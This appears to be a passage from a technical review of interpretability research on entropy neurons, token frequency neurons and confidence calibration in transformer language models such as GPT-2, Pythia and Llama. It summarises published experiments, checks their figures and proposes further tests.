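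The cause of the difference is unknown. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that architecture and training settings might explain it but did not investigate them in detail. Size is unlikely to be the main factor, since the 80 percent group contains both the smallest and largest models in the table. The choice of a 1 percent null space could also matter. If the singular values of Pythia's or Gemma's unembedding don't drop sharply at that point, neurons that score well on ρ would write to directions that still affect the logits somewhat. This would be fairly easy to check.

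### Removing the normalization altogether

The other main test comes from *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, which shares no authors with the work by Stolfo and colleagues. The researchers replaced the divisor in each normalization step of the GPT-2 models with a constant, roughly its average over the training text. Doing this everywhere at once ruins a model, so they replaced the divisors one step at a time and fine-tuned in between, leaving the final normalization for last. While fine-tuning, they also added a penalty that encouraged residual stream vectors to have similar lengths at every token. The finished models were slightly worse at prediction, with losses 0.03 to 0.1 nats above the best comparison model on a filtered set of text.

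When the divisor is constant, a last-layer neuron can affect the output only through its direct contribution n·Ww. The GPT-2 medium result, in which ablating the three entropy neurons no longer had any effect, therefore also measures the direct effect, and it agrees with the freezing test that this effect is close to zero. It is a useful outside check, partly because Stolfo and colleagues give no separate figure for GPT-2 medium.

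Removing the normalization from GPT-2 medium lowered its average entropy and raised its expected calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, to 0.034. The paper prints the original model's error as 0.0019, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. Because the value lies far outside that interval, it is almost certainly a misprint for 0.019. The original GPT-2 XL's error of 0.022 is consistent with this. In that case, the error rose by about 80 percent, not eighteenfold as the printed figure implies.

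Disabling the three entropy neurons seems to account for roughly a quarter of this added overconfidence. In the original GPT-2 medium, ablating all three together lowers the entropy by a little over 3 percent, or about 0.09 nats, and changes the loss by only 0.1 percent. Removing the normalization lowered the entropy by 0.33 nats. The estimate is rough because there are other entropy neurons and fine-tuning can lower the entropy by itself.

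In a more direct test on GPT-2 small, the researchers ablated the top three entropy neurons in the control model, which they had fine-tuned with its LayerNorm intact, to see whether it would then behave like the model without LayerNorm. The average entropies matched at about 2.785 nats, but the losses still differed by about 0.06 nats, roughly as much as before the ablation. Losing the entropy neurons can therefore reproduce the overall confidence of the GPT-2 small model without LayerNorm, but not its worse predictions. Two models can have the same average entropy even if one is confident in the wrong places. The researchers suspect that attention heads and MLPs throughout the network also become worse at handling uncertainty when the size of their inputs varies more.

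Removing the normalization made GPT-2 medium much more overconfident, but not GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the study with 1.5 billion parameters. Calibration error in GPT-2 XL rose only from 0.022 to 0.025. Its entropy fell from 2.396 to 2.381 nats, but ordinary fine-tuning lowered it more, to 2.358. The paper also reports that ablating the top three entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 XL "caused confidence to increase rather than decrease", unlike in the smaller models. But ablation lowered the entropy in GPT-2 medium, so it increased confidence there too. Most likely the quoted sentence is reversed, and ablation raised the entropy in GPT-2 XL. If so, the top neurons in that model sharpen the distribution on average, as they would if the residual stream usually pointed against their output weights.

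GPT-2 XL without normalization had an average loss of 130 nats on an unfiltered test set, compared with 2.4 for the original, because it failed on three of the 10,000 sequences. Those sequences contained tabs or other characters missing from the fine-tuning text, and the loss at some tokens ran into the millions. Normalization prevents such failures by fixing the length of the vector that reaches the unembedding, so no input can make the logits arbitrarily large. This protection applies to every token and doesn't depend on entropy neurons. Losing it may cause some of the overconfidence that appears when researchers remove LayerNorm.

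### Which models researchers have tested

All of this evidence comes from open models of up to about 8 billion parameters. The largest model in the freezing test is LLaMA2 7B. The normalization-removal study covers only the four sizes of GPT-2 and lists more recent models as future work. *Context Copying Modulation* extends the search to Pythia 1.4B, Phi-1.5, Mistral 7B and Llama-3-8B, but it identifies the neurons only by LogitVar and ρ and does not separate total from direct effects. So there is no measurement of how much rescaling the entropy neurons do in Llama-3-8B, the model that the original description fits least well.

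No replication of the freezing test on a larger or more recent model seems to have appeared by October 2026, though a small one could easily have been missed. The closest recent work is *The Direction of Ignorance* (September 2026), which cites earlier research on entropy neurons but focuses on token frequencies. It argues that models store overall token frequencies as a single direction in the unembedding matrix, and that this accounts for the token frequency neurons Stolfo and colleagues described. Finding the direction takes one least-squares calculation on the unembedding and the token counts, without running the model. The paper contrasts this with searching and ablating tens of thousands of neurons.

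The contrast is fair for ablation but less so for the first stage of the search, since LogitVar and ρ also need only the weights. For a model with public weights, a researcher could compute both for the last layer and then run the freezing test on the few neurons that stand out. The method is not restricted to small models, but it requires access to the weights and activations, so only the developers could run it on closed models.

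## What makes entropy neurons fire

The tests so far measure how entropy neurons affect the output. Whether they monitor it depends on their input weights, because a neuron can respond only to what those weights read from the residual stream.

### What a last-layer neuron can read

In the last layer of GPT-2 small, the attention heads first add their output to the residual stream. All 3,072 MLP neurons then read the resulting vector at the same time, and their combined output goes straight to the final normalization. An entropy neuron can therefore respond at most to the provisional distribution that this vector would yield before the MLP's output is added. The final distribution also depends on the output of the other neurons in the layer.

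The result isn't available at the next token either. Attention heads can read earlier positions, but each layer's heads read them as they were before that layer's MLP, so no head reads what the last MLP wrote. A last-layer entropy neuron can influence later computation only through the token that the program picks from the distribution, and that token is the same input whether its probability was 0.3 or 0.9. When the model processes a fixed text, even this link is missing because the next token comes from the text. G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that a model's outputs never affect its later inputs during pretraining.

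In engineering, a feedback controller measures the quantity it regulates and keeps adjusting until the measurement is right, as a thermostat does with room temperature. An open-loop controller follows a rule without measuring the result. For example, a water heater might measure the temperature of only the incoming water and use a fixed table to heat colder water more. If the table is wrong, or a second heater is on the same pipe, the water may come out too hot, and the heater won't correct it.

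An entropy neuron may respond to the provisional distribution, but it gets no signal about whether its adjustment was too large or too small. The six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small's last layer can't adjust to one another either, because the layer computes their activations in parallel. When an entropy neuron is in an earlier layer, such as neuron 2882 in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium, the next layer can respond to its output, but that response never reaches the neuron.

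The final output distribution does provide feedback during training. The loss depends on that distribution, and each training step changes the neuron's weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. After training, the neuron applies the resulting rule without further feedback.

Open-loop control can include monitoring in Nelson and Narens's sense, since the thermometer at the inlet supplies information about the water. It excludes only checking the result. A student who has reread a chapter can ask herself again whether she understands it, but an entropy neuron cannot check the same prediction again.

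### Why one neuron can't easily read confidence

Even the provisional distribution is hard for a single neuron to read. Before applying the curve σ, a neuron computes only a weighted sum of the vector's components, r·x. Suppose the model is confident about some token t, so that x points roughly along uₜ, that token's row of the unembedding matrix. The neuron's reading is then roughly proportional to r·uₜ. A neuron that fired whenever the model was confident, whatever the token, would need r·uₜ to be positive for every t. But subtracting the average row from every row leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and the rows then sum to zero, so

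Σₜ r·uₜ = 0

If r·uₜ is positive for some tokens, it must be negative for others, so the neuron would respond in opposite ways to confidence about the two groups of tokens.

One way around this is for earlier layers to compute a measure of confidence and write it along a single direction, which the neuron could then read. The other uses the normalization before the MLP. Suppose the residual stream has a constant component of length 6 in the null space and a component of length 8 in the directions that affect the logits. Its total length is 10, and the constant component is 0.6 of that. If the other component grows to 11, the total length becomes about 12.5 and the constant component's share falls to 0.48. A neuron whose input weights point against the constant component would then fire more strongly. It would respond to the overall size of the logits, but not to whether one token is ahead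 of the rest.

There is some evidence that entropy neurons read from the null space. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compares the reading and writing weights of neurons in models with gated MLPs. It identifies two entropy neurons among the 352,256 neurons of the open model OLMo-7B. Both are in the last layer and are "conditional depletion" neurons. Such a neuron has one set of reading weights that points roughly opposite to its writing weights, with a cosine below −0.5, and a second set, the gate, that is closer to perpendicular to the writing weights. When the gate is open, the neuron mostly removes the component it detects.

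Since these two neurons write mostly into the null space, a good part of their reading weights must lie there too. By the length formula, removing a null-space component shortens the vector and sharpens the distribution. So these neurons seem to read how much length is already in the null space, which helps set the temperature. But the gate determines when they act, and the study, which classified the two neurons by their weights, doesn't examine what opens it. The researchers stored the texts that activated each neuron most strongly, but their main case studies cover only neurons that promote or suppress particular tokens.

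### Repeated passages in GPT-2 small

The best evidence about what drives entropy neurons on real text comes from repeated passages. Stolfo and colleagues took 100-token passages from C4 and put a second copy directly after each. GPT-2 small can predict most of the second copy by induction, so its loss and output entropy drop sharply there. The average activation of four of the six entropy neurons (584, 2123, 2378 and 2910) changed substantially in the second copy. In both GPT-2 small and LLaMA2 7B, entropy neurons were among the last-layer neurons whose activation changed most.

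The pattern also appeared in 1,000 ordinary web texts that happened to contain the same six tokens twice, but the changes were smaller. Neuron 2378 had the largest effect on the output in both settings. It raises the entropy, which counteracts the confidence that induction produces.

To test whether the induction heads cause the change, Stolfo and colleagues forced each of the three strongest, L5H1 (head 1 of layer 5), L5H5 and L6H9, to attend only to the first token of the text. Heads normally attend to this token, the usual attention sink, when they are idle.

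Idling L5H1 lowered the average activation of neuron 2378 during the second copy from about 9 to about 4. Idling L5H5 or L6H9 alone made little difference, but idling them together with L5H1 lowered the activation further, close to its level in the first copy. Neurons 584, 2123 and 2910 also became much less active without L5H1. Idling control heads, which came from the same two layers but usually attend to the first token and don't perform induction, had little effect. So induction heads drive most of these neurons, and L5H1 matters most.

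A head could drive the neuron through information about the particular token to copy, or through something in its output that is the same in every repeat. To separate the two, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over all second copies, which keeps what the head adds during every repeat and removes what is specific to one token. Averaging L5H1's output lowered neuron 2378's activation only from about 9 to about 8, whereas idling the head lowers it by about 5. Roughly 80 percent of the head's influence on the neuron remains without token-specific information, so most of the drive from L5H1 is a signal that induction has occurred, whichever token the model is about to copy.

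The generic signal isn't enough. When Stolfo and colleagues put the same average output into the first copy, where nothing had repeated yet, the entropy neurons hardly responded. They suggest that later components might combine the induction signal with the output of duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, and send a trigger signal only when both are present. They did not test this and describe their evidence for the induction signal as preliminary.

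### A neuron that fires at the start of a repeat

Unlike the other four neurons that respond to repetition, neuron 2870 fires strongly on the first few tokens of a repeat and then becomes less active. Neuron 2378 becomes more active as the repeat goes on. Both neurons raise the entropy.

This could be useful because copying is least reliable at the start of a repeat. If a text mentions "Mr. Smith" and later has "Mr." again, the next word may be "Smith" or another name. After a long run of matching tokens, the match is much more likely to continue.

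Idling L5H1 also makes neuron 2870 fire less on the first few tokens of the repeat and more on the rest, so the head first excites the neuron and then suppresses it. Earlier research found that L5H1 specializes in long repeats, and Stolfo and colleagues think this specialization lets neuron 2870 fire only at the beginning.

Neuron 2870's activity fits the stage of the repeat better than it fits how peaked the model's prediction is. If the neuron simply tracked peakedness, it would stay active throughout the second copy, where the output entropy is low. This also explains why different neurons stand out in repeats of different lengths. Neuron 2870 is active throughout a six-token repeat, while the neurons that stand out in 100-token repeats are those whose activation keeps rising.

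### The indirect route from induction heads

L5H1 is in layer 5 and the entropy neurons are in layer 11, so the signal could reach them directly through the residual stream or through the layers between. To compare these routes, Stolfo and colleagues computed how much each component's output contributes to a neuron's input, which is the dot product of that output with the neuron's input weights after normalization. They did this for the second copy of the repeated passages, and again after replacing the first copy with an unrelated passage, so that the same 100 tokens no longer repeated anything. The difference in contributions shows which components account for the change in activation.

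The induction heads made a strong direct contribution to neuron 2870. For the other five neurons, the largest direct contributions came from L11H8, an attention head in the last layer, and from the MLPs of layers 8 to 10. For neurons that became more active during the repeat, the induction heads' direct contribution was often negative, and it became more negative when the text repeated. But idling these heads made the neurons less active, so some component between the heads and the neurons must turn the negative direct contribution into a positive overall effect.

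Stolfo and colleagues propose that L11H8 and the MLPs of layers 8 to 10 pass the signal from the induction heads to the entropy neurons. The calculation shows that these components feed the neurons more strongly during a repeat, but it doesn't show that the induction heads cause the increase. Idling L5H1 and measuring how much the four components' contributions change would test whether they do.

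The indirect route makes it harder to tell what the neurons respond to. By layer 8 the model has already formed a rough prediction, and any of these later components could respond to that prediction. The signal that reaches neuron 2378 may have started as an induction signal and picked up information about the prediction on the way.

### Three things the signal might track

During a repeated passage, at least three things happen at once:

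- **The text is repeating.** This is a fact about the input.
- **The model's copying heads are active.** This is a fact about the model's processing, but not about its prediction.
- **The provisional distribution is too peaked.** Only in this case would the neuron be monitoring the output distribution, as far as a last-layer neuron can.

When a passage repeats, the copying heads find the earlier copy and promote the token that came next in it, which makes the provisional distribution peaked. A neuron that tracked the repetition, the copying heads' activity, or the peakedness of the distribution would become more active in the second copy. The table lists what Stolfo and colleagues measured for neuron 2378.

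| Passage | Output of L5H1 | Activation of neuron 2378 |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | normal | low |
| First copy | its average during repeats | little changed |
| Second copy | normal | about 9 |
| Second copy | idle | about 4 |
| Second copy | its average during repeats | about 8 |

The result for the first copy with L5H1's average output counts against the simplest version of the second candidate, in which L5H1's output is the whole signal. With L5H1 idle on the second copy, the activation falls by more than half even though the text still repeats, which counts against a repetition signal that bypasses the induction heads. So neuron 2378 seems to need both repeated text and working copying heads. This fits the suggestion by Stolfo and colleagues that some component combines the two signals. But a peaked provisional distribution also requires both, since copying makes the model confident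 only when there is something to copy and the heads copy it.

The last row seems to count against the third candidate, because L5H1's average output doesn't point to the token to copy, yet the neuron stays active. But L5H5, L6H9 and other heads still copy and could keep the prediction confident without L5H1. Stolfo and colleagues recorded the neuron's activation under these interventions but not the provisional distribution, so we don't know whether that distribution stayed peaked.

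Under the third candidate, a neuron that responds to overconfidence would need information about how reliable the prediction is, as well as how peaked the distribution is. A probability of 0.95 for "Smith" is too high if copying is right 70 percent of the time in such places, and about right if copying is right 95 percent of the time. A neuron that responded only to peakedness could not distinguish these cases, and would flatten every confident prediction by an amount that was useful on average during training. The length of the repeat indicates how reliable copying is, and neuron 2870 seems to be sensitive to it.

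The first two candidates are probably separable in some models. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compares the layers that contain induction heads with the layers that contain neurons responding to repeated text. In Gemma-2B, the two groups are concentrated partly in the same layers, but in Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, their layers don't match closely. The mismatch suggests that models may detect repetition by means other than their induction heads, although components in different layers can still depend on each other.

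### An experiment that would separate them

A researcher could test whether entropy neurons respond to the spread of the provisional logits or to the induction signal by varying each while holding the other fixed.

The first half can build on the averaging method. Each copying head's output during a repeat is the sum of its average induction output and a remainder that is specific to the current token:

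output = average + λ · remainder

Setting λ to 1 gives the normal output, and setting it to 0 gives the averaged output that Stolfo and colleagues used. Values between 0 and 1 would shrink the copied token's lead, and values above 1 would increase it, while the average part, which contains the generic signal, stays the same. The researcher would change λ for all the strong copying heads together, so that the others can't compensate for a change in one. At each value of λ, they would record the activation of neuron 2378 and the entropy of the provisional distribution. If the neuron tracks the provisional distribution, its activation should rise as that entropy falls. If it tracks the induction signal, its activation should barely change.

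In the reverse test, the researcher would gradually shrink the average part and leave the remainder unchanged. This may also change the provisional distribution, so they would need to correct for that, for example by adding a small multiple of the leading token's unembedding row to the residual stream before layer 8. If the activation falls while the provisional entropy stays the same, the neuron is responding to the induction signal itself. If the activation also stays the same, the induction signal matters only through its effect on the prediction.

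Both interventions have a weakness. The remainder may contain more than the identity of the token to copy, such as how long the match has been, and a neuron like 2870 could respond to that. Artificially changed activations can also fall outside the range seen on real text.

Comparing ordinary texts would therefore help check whether a neuron tracks peakedness or repetition. A famous quotation or the last piece of a long place name can make the model's next-token prediction almost certain without any repetition in the text. A neuron that tracks peakedness should fire there as much as it does in a repeat with the same provisional entropy. The opposite case requires repeated text where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain. *Context Copying Modulation* already uses prompts that could work, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The copying heads favor "Italy"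 and the model's training favors "France", so the provisional distribution may well be split even though the text repeats.

With a large sample of such texts, a researcher could also regress the neuron's activation on both the provisional entropy and the strength of the induction signal. The sample has to include both kinds of unusual text, because in ordinary repeated passages the two variables are so closely correlated that a regression couldn't attribute the neuron's activity to either one.

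### What research since 2024 has measured

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run this kind of test or regressed entropy neurons' activation on the entropy of the provisional distribution. *Context Copying Modulation* doesn't measure what makes the neurons fire, and its limitations section leaves open why these particular neurons suppress copying.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares base models with versions trained further, usually to turn them into assistants. The two differ in confidence, but their entropy neurons largely overlap and have similar output weights. The paper takes this as evidence that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. But a neuron with the same output weights could fire much more or less if further training changed the layers that feed it. Ruling this out would require comparing the neurons' activations in both models on the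 same texts.

The closest work is by G. and Lindsey, who studied Llama-3.1-70B and did not focus on entropy neurons. They grouped tokens by how uncertain the model's next prediction was and averaged the activations at layer 21 of 80 within each group. The averages formed an ordered curve, so the model's output entropy can be read from its activations well before the last layer. But pushing the activations along this curve in the assistant model barely changed the output entropy, so the later layers didn't seem to use this information to set the model's confidence.

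Pushing the activations along a different curve, one that tracked input surprise, did change the output entropy. Input surprise is how unlikely the latest token was according to the model's own earlier predictions. Moving toward higher surprise made the next prediction less certain, and moving toward lower surprise made it more certain. G. and Lindsey found the same relation without changing the activations, by appending a likely or an unlikely token to a fixed text and measuring the entropy of the next prediction. The more surprising the token was compared with what the model expected, the more the entropy rose. The relation was roughly linear and about equally strong in the base model and the assistant model. They don't know how the surprise signal changes the output entropy, so entropy neurons could be part of the mechanism.

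Input surprise is a fourth candidate for what drives entropy neurons during repetition. In the second copy of a passage, the model has just predicted most of the tokens, so surprise is low whenever the other three signals are high. Surprise is closer to feedback than the other candidates because it depends on how the model's last prediction turned out. It still wouldn't give a neuron feedback on its own adjustment, since later positions have no access to the last MLP's output. A researcher could hold surprise fixed in the separating experiment by changing the heads' output only at the position where they record the neuron, because the model's earlier predictions and the latest token's surprise would then stay the same.

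## What the regulation does to predictions

Researchers haven't settled what entropy neurons respond to, but their effect on predictions is easier to measure.

### Hedging against confident errors

Stolfo and colleagues measured how neuron 2378, the GPT-2 small neuron with the largest effect on repeated text, changes the loss at each token. They clipped the neuron, resetting its activation to its average wherever it rose above that average. Clipping slightly lowered the loss on tokens that the model had predicted correctly, but sharply raised it where the model had confidently predicted the wrong token. They describe the neuron as hedging, because it slightly raises the loss on correct predictions but prevents very large losses on confident errors.

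In one web text, the model confidently predicts "otherapy" after the token "Mes", but the text continues differently. Neuron 2378 fires at "Mes" and flattens the output distribution, so the loss is smaller than it would be with the neuron clipped. Clipping the strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B, neuron 3228 of the last layer, also lowers the entropy, which raises the loss on wrong predictions and lowers it on correct ones.

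Flattening a prediction can lower the model's average loss. Suppose there are only two tokens, with logits of 6 and 0, so the model gives the leading token a probability of about 0.998. Its loss is 0.002 nats if that token is correct and 6.0 nats if it isn't. If an entropy neuron makes the residual stream vector 1.5 times as long, the logits shrink to 4 and 0, and the two losses become 0.018 and 4.0. The flattening raises the loss by 0.016 nats when the model is right and lowers it by about 2 nats when the model is wrong, so the average loss falls as long as the model is wrong in more than about 0.8 percent of such cases.

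When Stolfo and colleagues clipped neuron 2378's activation in the second copy of a repeated passage to its average from the first copy, the output entropy fell by up to 70 percent. In ordinary web texts containing a six-token repeat, it fell by up to 20 percent. Copying had already made the entropy low in the repeated passages, so the 70 percent drop may be modest in nats.

### Why any flattening produces the same pattern

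The pattern of losses doesn't show that neuron 2378 can distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. If L is the loss at one token and T the temperature, then

dL/dT = (zₜ − z̄) / T²

where zₜ is the original logit of the correct token and z̄ is the average of all the original logits, weighted by the probabilities at temperature T. When the correct token has the highest logit, zₜ is above this average, so flattening always raises the loss. When the correct token's logit is far below the average, flattening lowers the loss, and the further below it is, the more the loss falls. A researcher who raised the temperature at randomly chosen tokens would see the same small costs and large savings.

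The argument that the neuron is selective is indirect. If the model needed the same amount of flattening everywhere, training could shrink the unembedding matrix instead of maintaining a neuron with large weights. The neuron's varying activity suggests that some tokens need more flattening than others. But the variation could depend on the type of text, such as the start of a repeated passage, rather than on whether the prediction is correct.

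A direct test would compare the neuron's activation before correct and incorrect predictions, using many confident predictions with similar provisional distributions. If the neuron fired more before errors, its activation would carry information about the prediction's reliability that the distribution's shape does not provide, which would be a form of what Liu and colleagues call metacognitive sensitivity. Stolfo and colleagues report no such comparison, and the "Mes" example is a single case.

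### Token frequency neurons as a second route

A model can also lower its confidence by moving its prediction toward the frequencies of tokens in its training text, which are the best prediction when the context isn't useful. Stolfo and colleagues tested for this in Pythia 410M, whose training text is public. Over 10,000 tokens, the higher the output entropy, the closer the model's distribution was to the token frequencies, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

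They defined a frequency direction v in the space of logits. Its entry for each token is the logarithm of the token's frequency, minus the average of these logarithms over the vocabulary. Adding v to the logits multiplies every token's probability by its frequency, and subtracting v divides by it. (In both cases the softmax then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.)

To find neurons that work through this direction, they adapted the test in which they froze the normalization. They ablated a neuron, which changed the logits from z to z⁻, and then restored the part of the logits that lies along v:

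z̃ = z⁻ + ((z·v − z⁻·v) / |v|²) v

The change in loss from z to z̃ is the neuron's direct effect, which doesn't depend on the frequency direction. If the direct effect is much smaller than the total effect, the neuron works largely through token frequencies. In Pythia 1B and GPT-2 small, one group of neurons had about 60 percent of its effect along the frequency direction. Ablating these neurons in Pythia 1B moved the output toward or away from the token frequencies about as much as ablating entropy neurons did. In GPT-2 small, ablating entropy neurons moved it much more. The GPT-2 result is less exact because OpenAI never released the training text, so Stolfo and colleagues estimated the frequencies from a similar collection.

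Stolfo and colleagues' main example is neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M. Higher activation moves the model's output distribution toward the token frequency distribution and raises its entropy, which increases the loss on correct predictions. Surprisingly, the neuron does this by lowering the logits of common tokens and raising those of rare ones. The researchers infer that the model tends to predict common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants, so suppressing those tokens brings the output closer to the frequency distribution.

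Suppose three tokens have training frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Subtracting v from the logits changes the probabilities to 0.76, 0.14 and 0.10. These are much closer to the training frequencies, although the two rarer tokens gained probability and the most common one lost it. The entropy rises from 0.38 to 0.71 nats.

On repeated text, however, neuron 417 has the opposite effect and sharpens the distribution. Its activation rises there, and clipping it increases the entropy. Clipping also tends to raise the loss slightly where it was low and lower it where it was high, the reverse of the pattern for neuron 2378. Stolfo and colleagues take this as a sign that different mechanisms balance the output at different levels.

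The arithmetic suggests a simpler explanation. If the model in the example gives 0.90 to the rarest token and 0.02 to the most common, subtracting v raises the rarest token to 0.97 and lowers the entropy from 0.38 to 0.15. During a repeat, the model is confident about whichever token came next the first time, and many of these tokens are uncommon. In those cases, suppressing common tokens would make it more confident. Measuring the neuron's effect separately for common and rare predicted tokens would test this. If the explanation is right, neuron 417's activation alone doesn't determine whether the model becomes more or less confident. The same is true of entropy neurons, whose effect depends on the vector they add to.

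### When a prompt contradicts what the model learned

Entropy neurons should rarely change which token ranks first, unlike token frequency neurons, which favor some tokens over others. *Context Copying Modulation* tests this, although it was designed to study whether entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt.

Each of its prompts makes a false statement and then repeats the beginning of that statement, as in the example about Paris being the capital of Italy. The researchers picked false answers to which the model gave very low probability, so it was unlikely to have learned them in training. They classified the model's answer as coming from the context ("Italy"), from memory ("France") or from neither. They then set all the entropy neurons to their average activations at once and counted how many answers changed category. For comparison, they did the same with 100 random sets of the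 same number of other neurons.

The table gives the results in percent, with the average for the random sets in parentheses. The Q-value is the percentile of the entropy neurons' overall effect among the random sets, so a value of 99 places it in the top 1 percent.

| Model | Neither → context | Memory → context | All answers that changed category | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.2) | 1.0 | 99 |
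| Llama-3-8B | 6.2 (0.2) | 0.5 (0.9) | 0.5 | 99 |
| GPT-2 small | 3.3 (0.4) | 0.0 (1.2) | 0.3 | 98 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0 (0.7) | 0.0 (0.3) | 0.1 | 92.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.2 (0.6) | 0.5 | 91 |

The study concludes that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. The first column supports this for four of the five models, and the second column supports it for Mistral-7B. But the second column gives little support for the study's description of the neurons as favoring memory over context. In Llama-3-8B, GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B, ablating entropy neurons switched answers from memory to the context's answer less often than ablating random neurons did.

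The "neither" category is also mixed. When a prompt claimed that the capital of Harney County was Taiwan, Llama-3-8B answered "Burns", the actual county seat. The researchers counted this as "neither" because the model's answer without the false statement was "Oregon". Some switches from "neither" to the context's answer therefore replaced a reasonable answer from memory that the classification had missed.

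The overall effect is small. In Llama-3-8B, 9.4 percent of the answers in the "neither" category changed, but only 0.5 percent of all answers did, so at most about 6 percent of answers were originally in that category.

### Why rescaling cannot explain the changed answers

The researchers used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Rescaling all logits equally never changes which token is most probable, so if entropy neurons only changed the temperature, ablating them would change no answers. This also holds for answers with several tokens, because if the first token stays the same, the model receives the same input for the second, and so on.

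In Llama-3-8B the argument is especially clear. Its normalization has no bias term, so whether token a ranks above token b depends only on the sign of

(uₐ − u_b)·x + n (uₐ − u_b)·w

where uₐ and u_b are the two tokens' rows of the unembedding matrix, x is the residual stream vector without the neuron, and n and w are the neuron's activation and output weights. The divisor doesn't appear because it affects both logits equally. The neuron can therefore change the order only through the second term, its direct contribution to the two logits. That term would be zero if the neuron wrote purely into directions that the unembedding ignores. At least some of the answers that changed in Llama-3-8B must therefore come from effects on particular tokens. GPT-2, Pythia and Phi-1.5 use LayerNorm, whose bias can also reverse the order of two tokens when the vector's length changes, so the argument is weaker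 for them.

For an entropy neuron the second term is usually small, so it should matter mainly when two tokens are nearly tied. This fits the low overall rates of change. It also raises a question about the claim that these neurons specifically hold back copying. In Llama-3-8B, ablating them also moved 3.1 percent of the "neither" answers to memory, compared with 0.1 percent for random neurons. Perhaps the neurons affect near-ties between several kinds of answer, and the copied answer is often ranked second. A researcher could test this by holding the divisor fixed, ablating the neurons and measuring how the gap between the copied answer and its strongest competitor changes.

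The study also found that setting Llama-3-8B's entropy neurons to three standard deviations above their average changed the category of 99.5 percent of the answers. A temperature change could not do this either. A possible but untested explanation is that n was large enough for the second term to outweigh the first for almost every pair of tokens, so the neurons' own slight bias toward some tokens determined the answer. Such high activations may be rare on ordinary text.

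Entropy neurons are therefore only approximately temperature controls, as the freezing tests on Pythia and Gemma already suggested.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

If entropy neurons regulate confidence, changes in a model's confidence might come from changes in these neurons. One way to test this is to study post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports that base models are well calibrated on question-answering tasks when answers with the same meaning count as one answer, and that instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, systematically breaks this calibration.

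*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* looked for the cause in the entropy neurons of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In each base model and each post-trained version, the researchers selected the ten neurons with the lowest LogitVar from the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights. In all five comparisons, the base and post-trained versions had eight to ten of these neurons in common. For the shared neurons, a score combining weight norm and LogitVar differed between versions by an average of less than 2 percent of its typical value.

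The study's conclusion that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence goes beyond this result, because the researchers did not compare the neurons' activations. The selection method may also have missed the relevant neurons. If the entropy neurons in Llama-3.1-8B have small output weights, as those in Llama-3-8B do, a search restricted to the quarter of neurons with the largest output weights would exclude many of them.

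### Confidence correction before the last layer

Models may also adjust their confidence before the last layer. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, computed the provisional distribution after every layer of several open models and measured its accuracy and calibration. Their main test was MMLU, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

On the humanities questions, Phi-2's accuracy stayed near chance until about layer 22 and leveled off at about layer 26. The calibration error rose between layers 25 and 28 and then fell until layer 31, the last of the model's 32 layers. So the model had mostly settled on its answers by layer 26, became overconfident, and then became better calibrated with little change in accuracy. Joshi and colleagues call this last stage a confidence correction phase.

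They also found that a small push along one direction in the residual stream improved calibration without lowering accuracy. They say this only weakly suggests a calibration mechanism spread across layers.

Entropy neurons in layer 31 can't account for the part of the correction that happens before that layer. Neurons in layers 29 and 30 could contribute by writing into the null space, because their output stays in the residual stream and lengthens the vector at every later readout.

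The word "correction" may overstate what happens. The model never outputs the provisional distribution after layer 28, so training does not directly penalize overconfidence there. Later layers may just be finishing the computation. Even if they do reduce overconfidence, they could do so by a fixed amount that worked well during training, without detecting how reliable the current answer is.

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) provide some evidence on this in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*. They asked instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether news articles were real or fake. On the original articles, all three models became overconfident in the upper layers and then better calibrated in the last ones. On one dataset, LLaMA-3-8B finished with 87 percent accuracy and a calibration error of only 0.016.

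Singh and colleagues then tested the models on rewritten versions of the articles. A language model had put the fake news in the style of outlets such as CNN and the real news in the style of tabloids. Accuracy fell to between 56 and 69 percent of its original level, but confidence stayed high. Under the strongest of the four attacks, all three models did worse than chance on all three datasets. The late layers, which had improved calibration on the original articles, did not lower the models' confidence enough to match the drop in accuracy.

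This suggests that the adjustment follows a rule that works on familiar text and does not check whether the answer is right. But the rewriting might impair the models on any task, which Singh and colleagues say they have not ruled out. They also didn't measure entropy neurons, so the failure could come from other late components or from what earlier layers pass to them.

Another result suggests that much of the processing is the same whether or not the model is sure. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* tracks the probability of the model's final prediction across layers, in five models and 12 datasets, and finds largely similar curves for certain and uncertain outputs. If late layers responded strongly to the model's uncertainty, one might expect the curves to separate there. A few neurons could still act on particular tokens, as neuron 2378 does during repeats,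 without changing the curves much.

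## Other parts of a language model that respond to its own predictions

Nobody has shown whether entropy neurons read the model's provisional prediction. Researchers have shown, at least in part, that an attention head in GPT-2 small does, by examining its weights and by changing the prediction it receives. That evidence provides a standard for judging entropy neurons. Other components compensate for missing predictions or respond to tokens the model did not expect, but the evidence that they read a prediction varies widely.

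### A head that suppresses copied words

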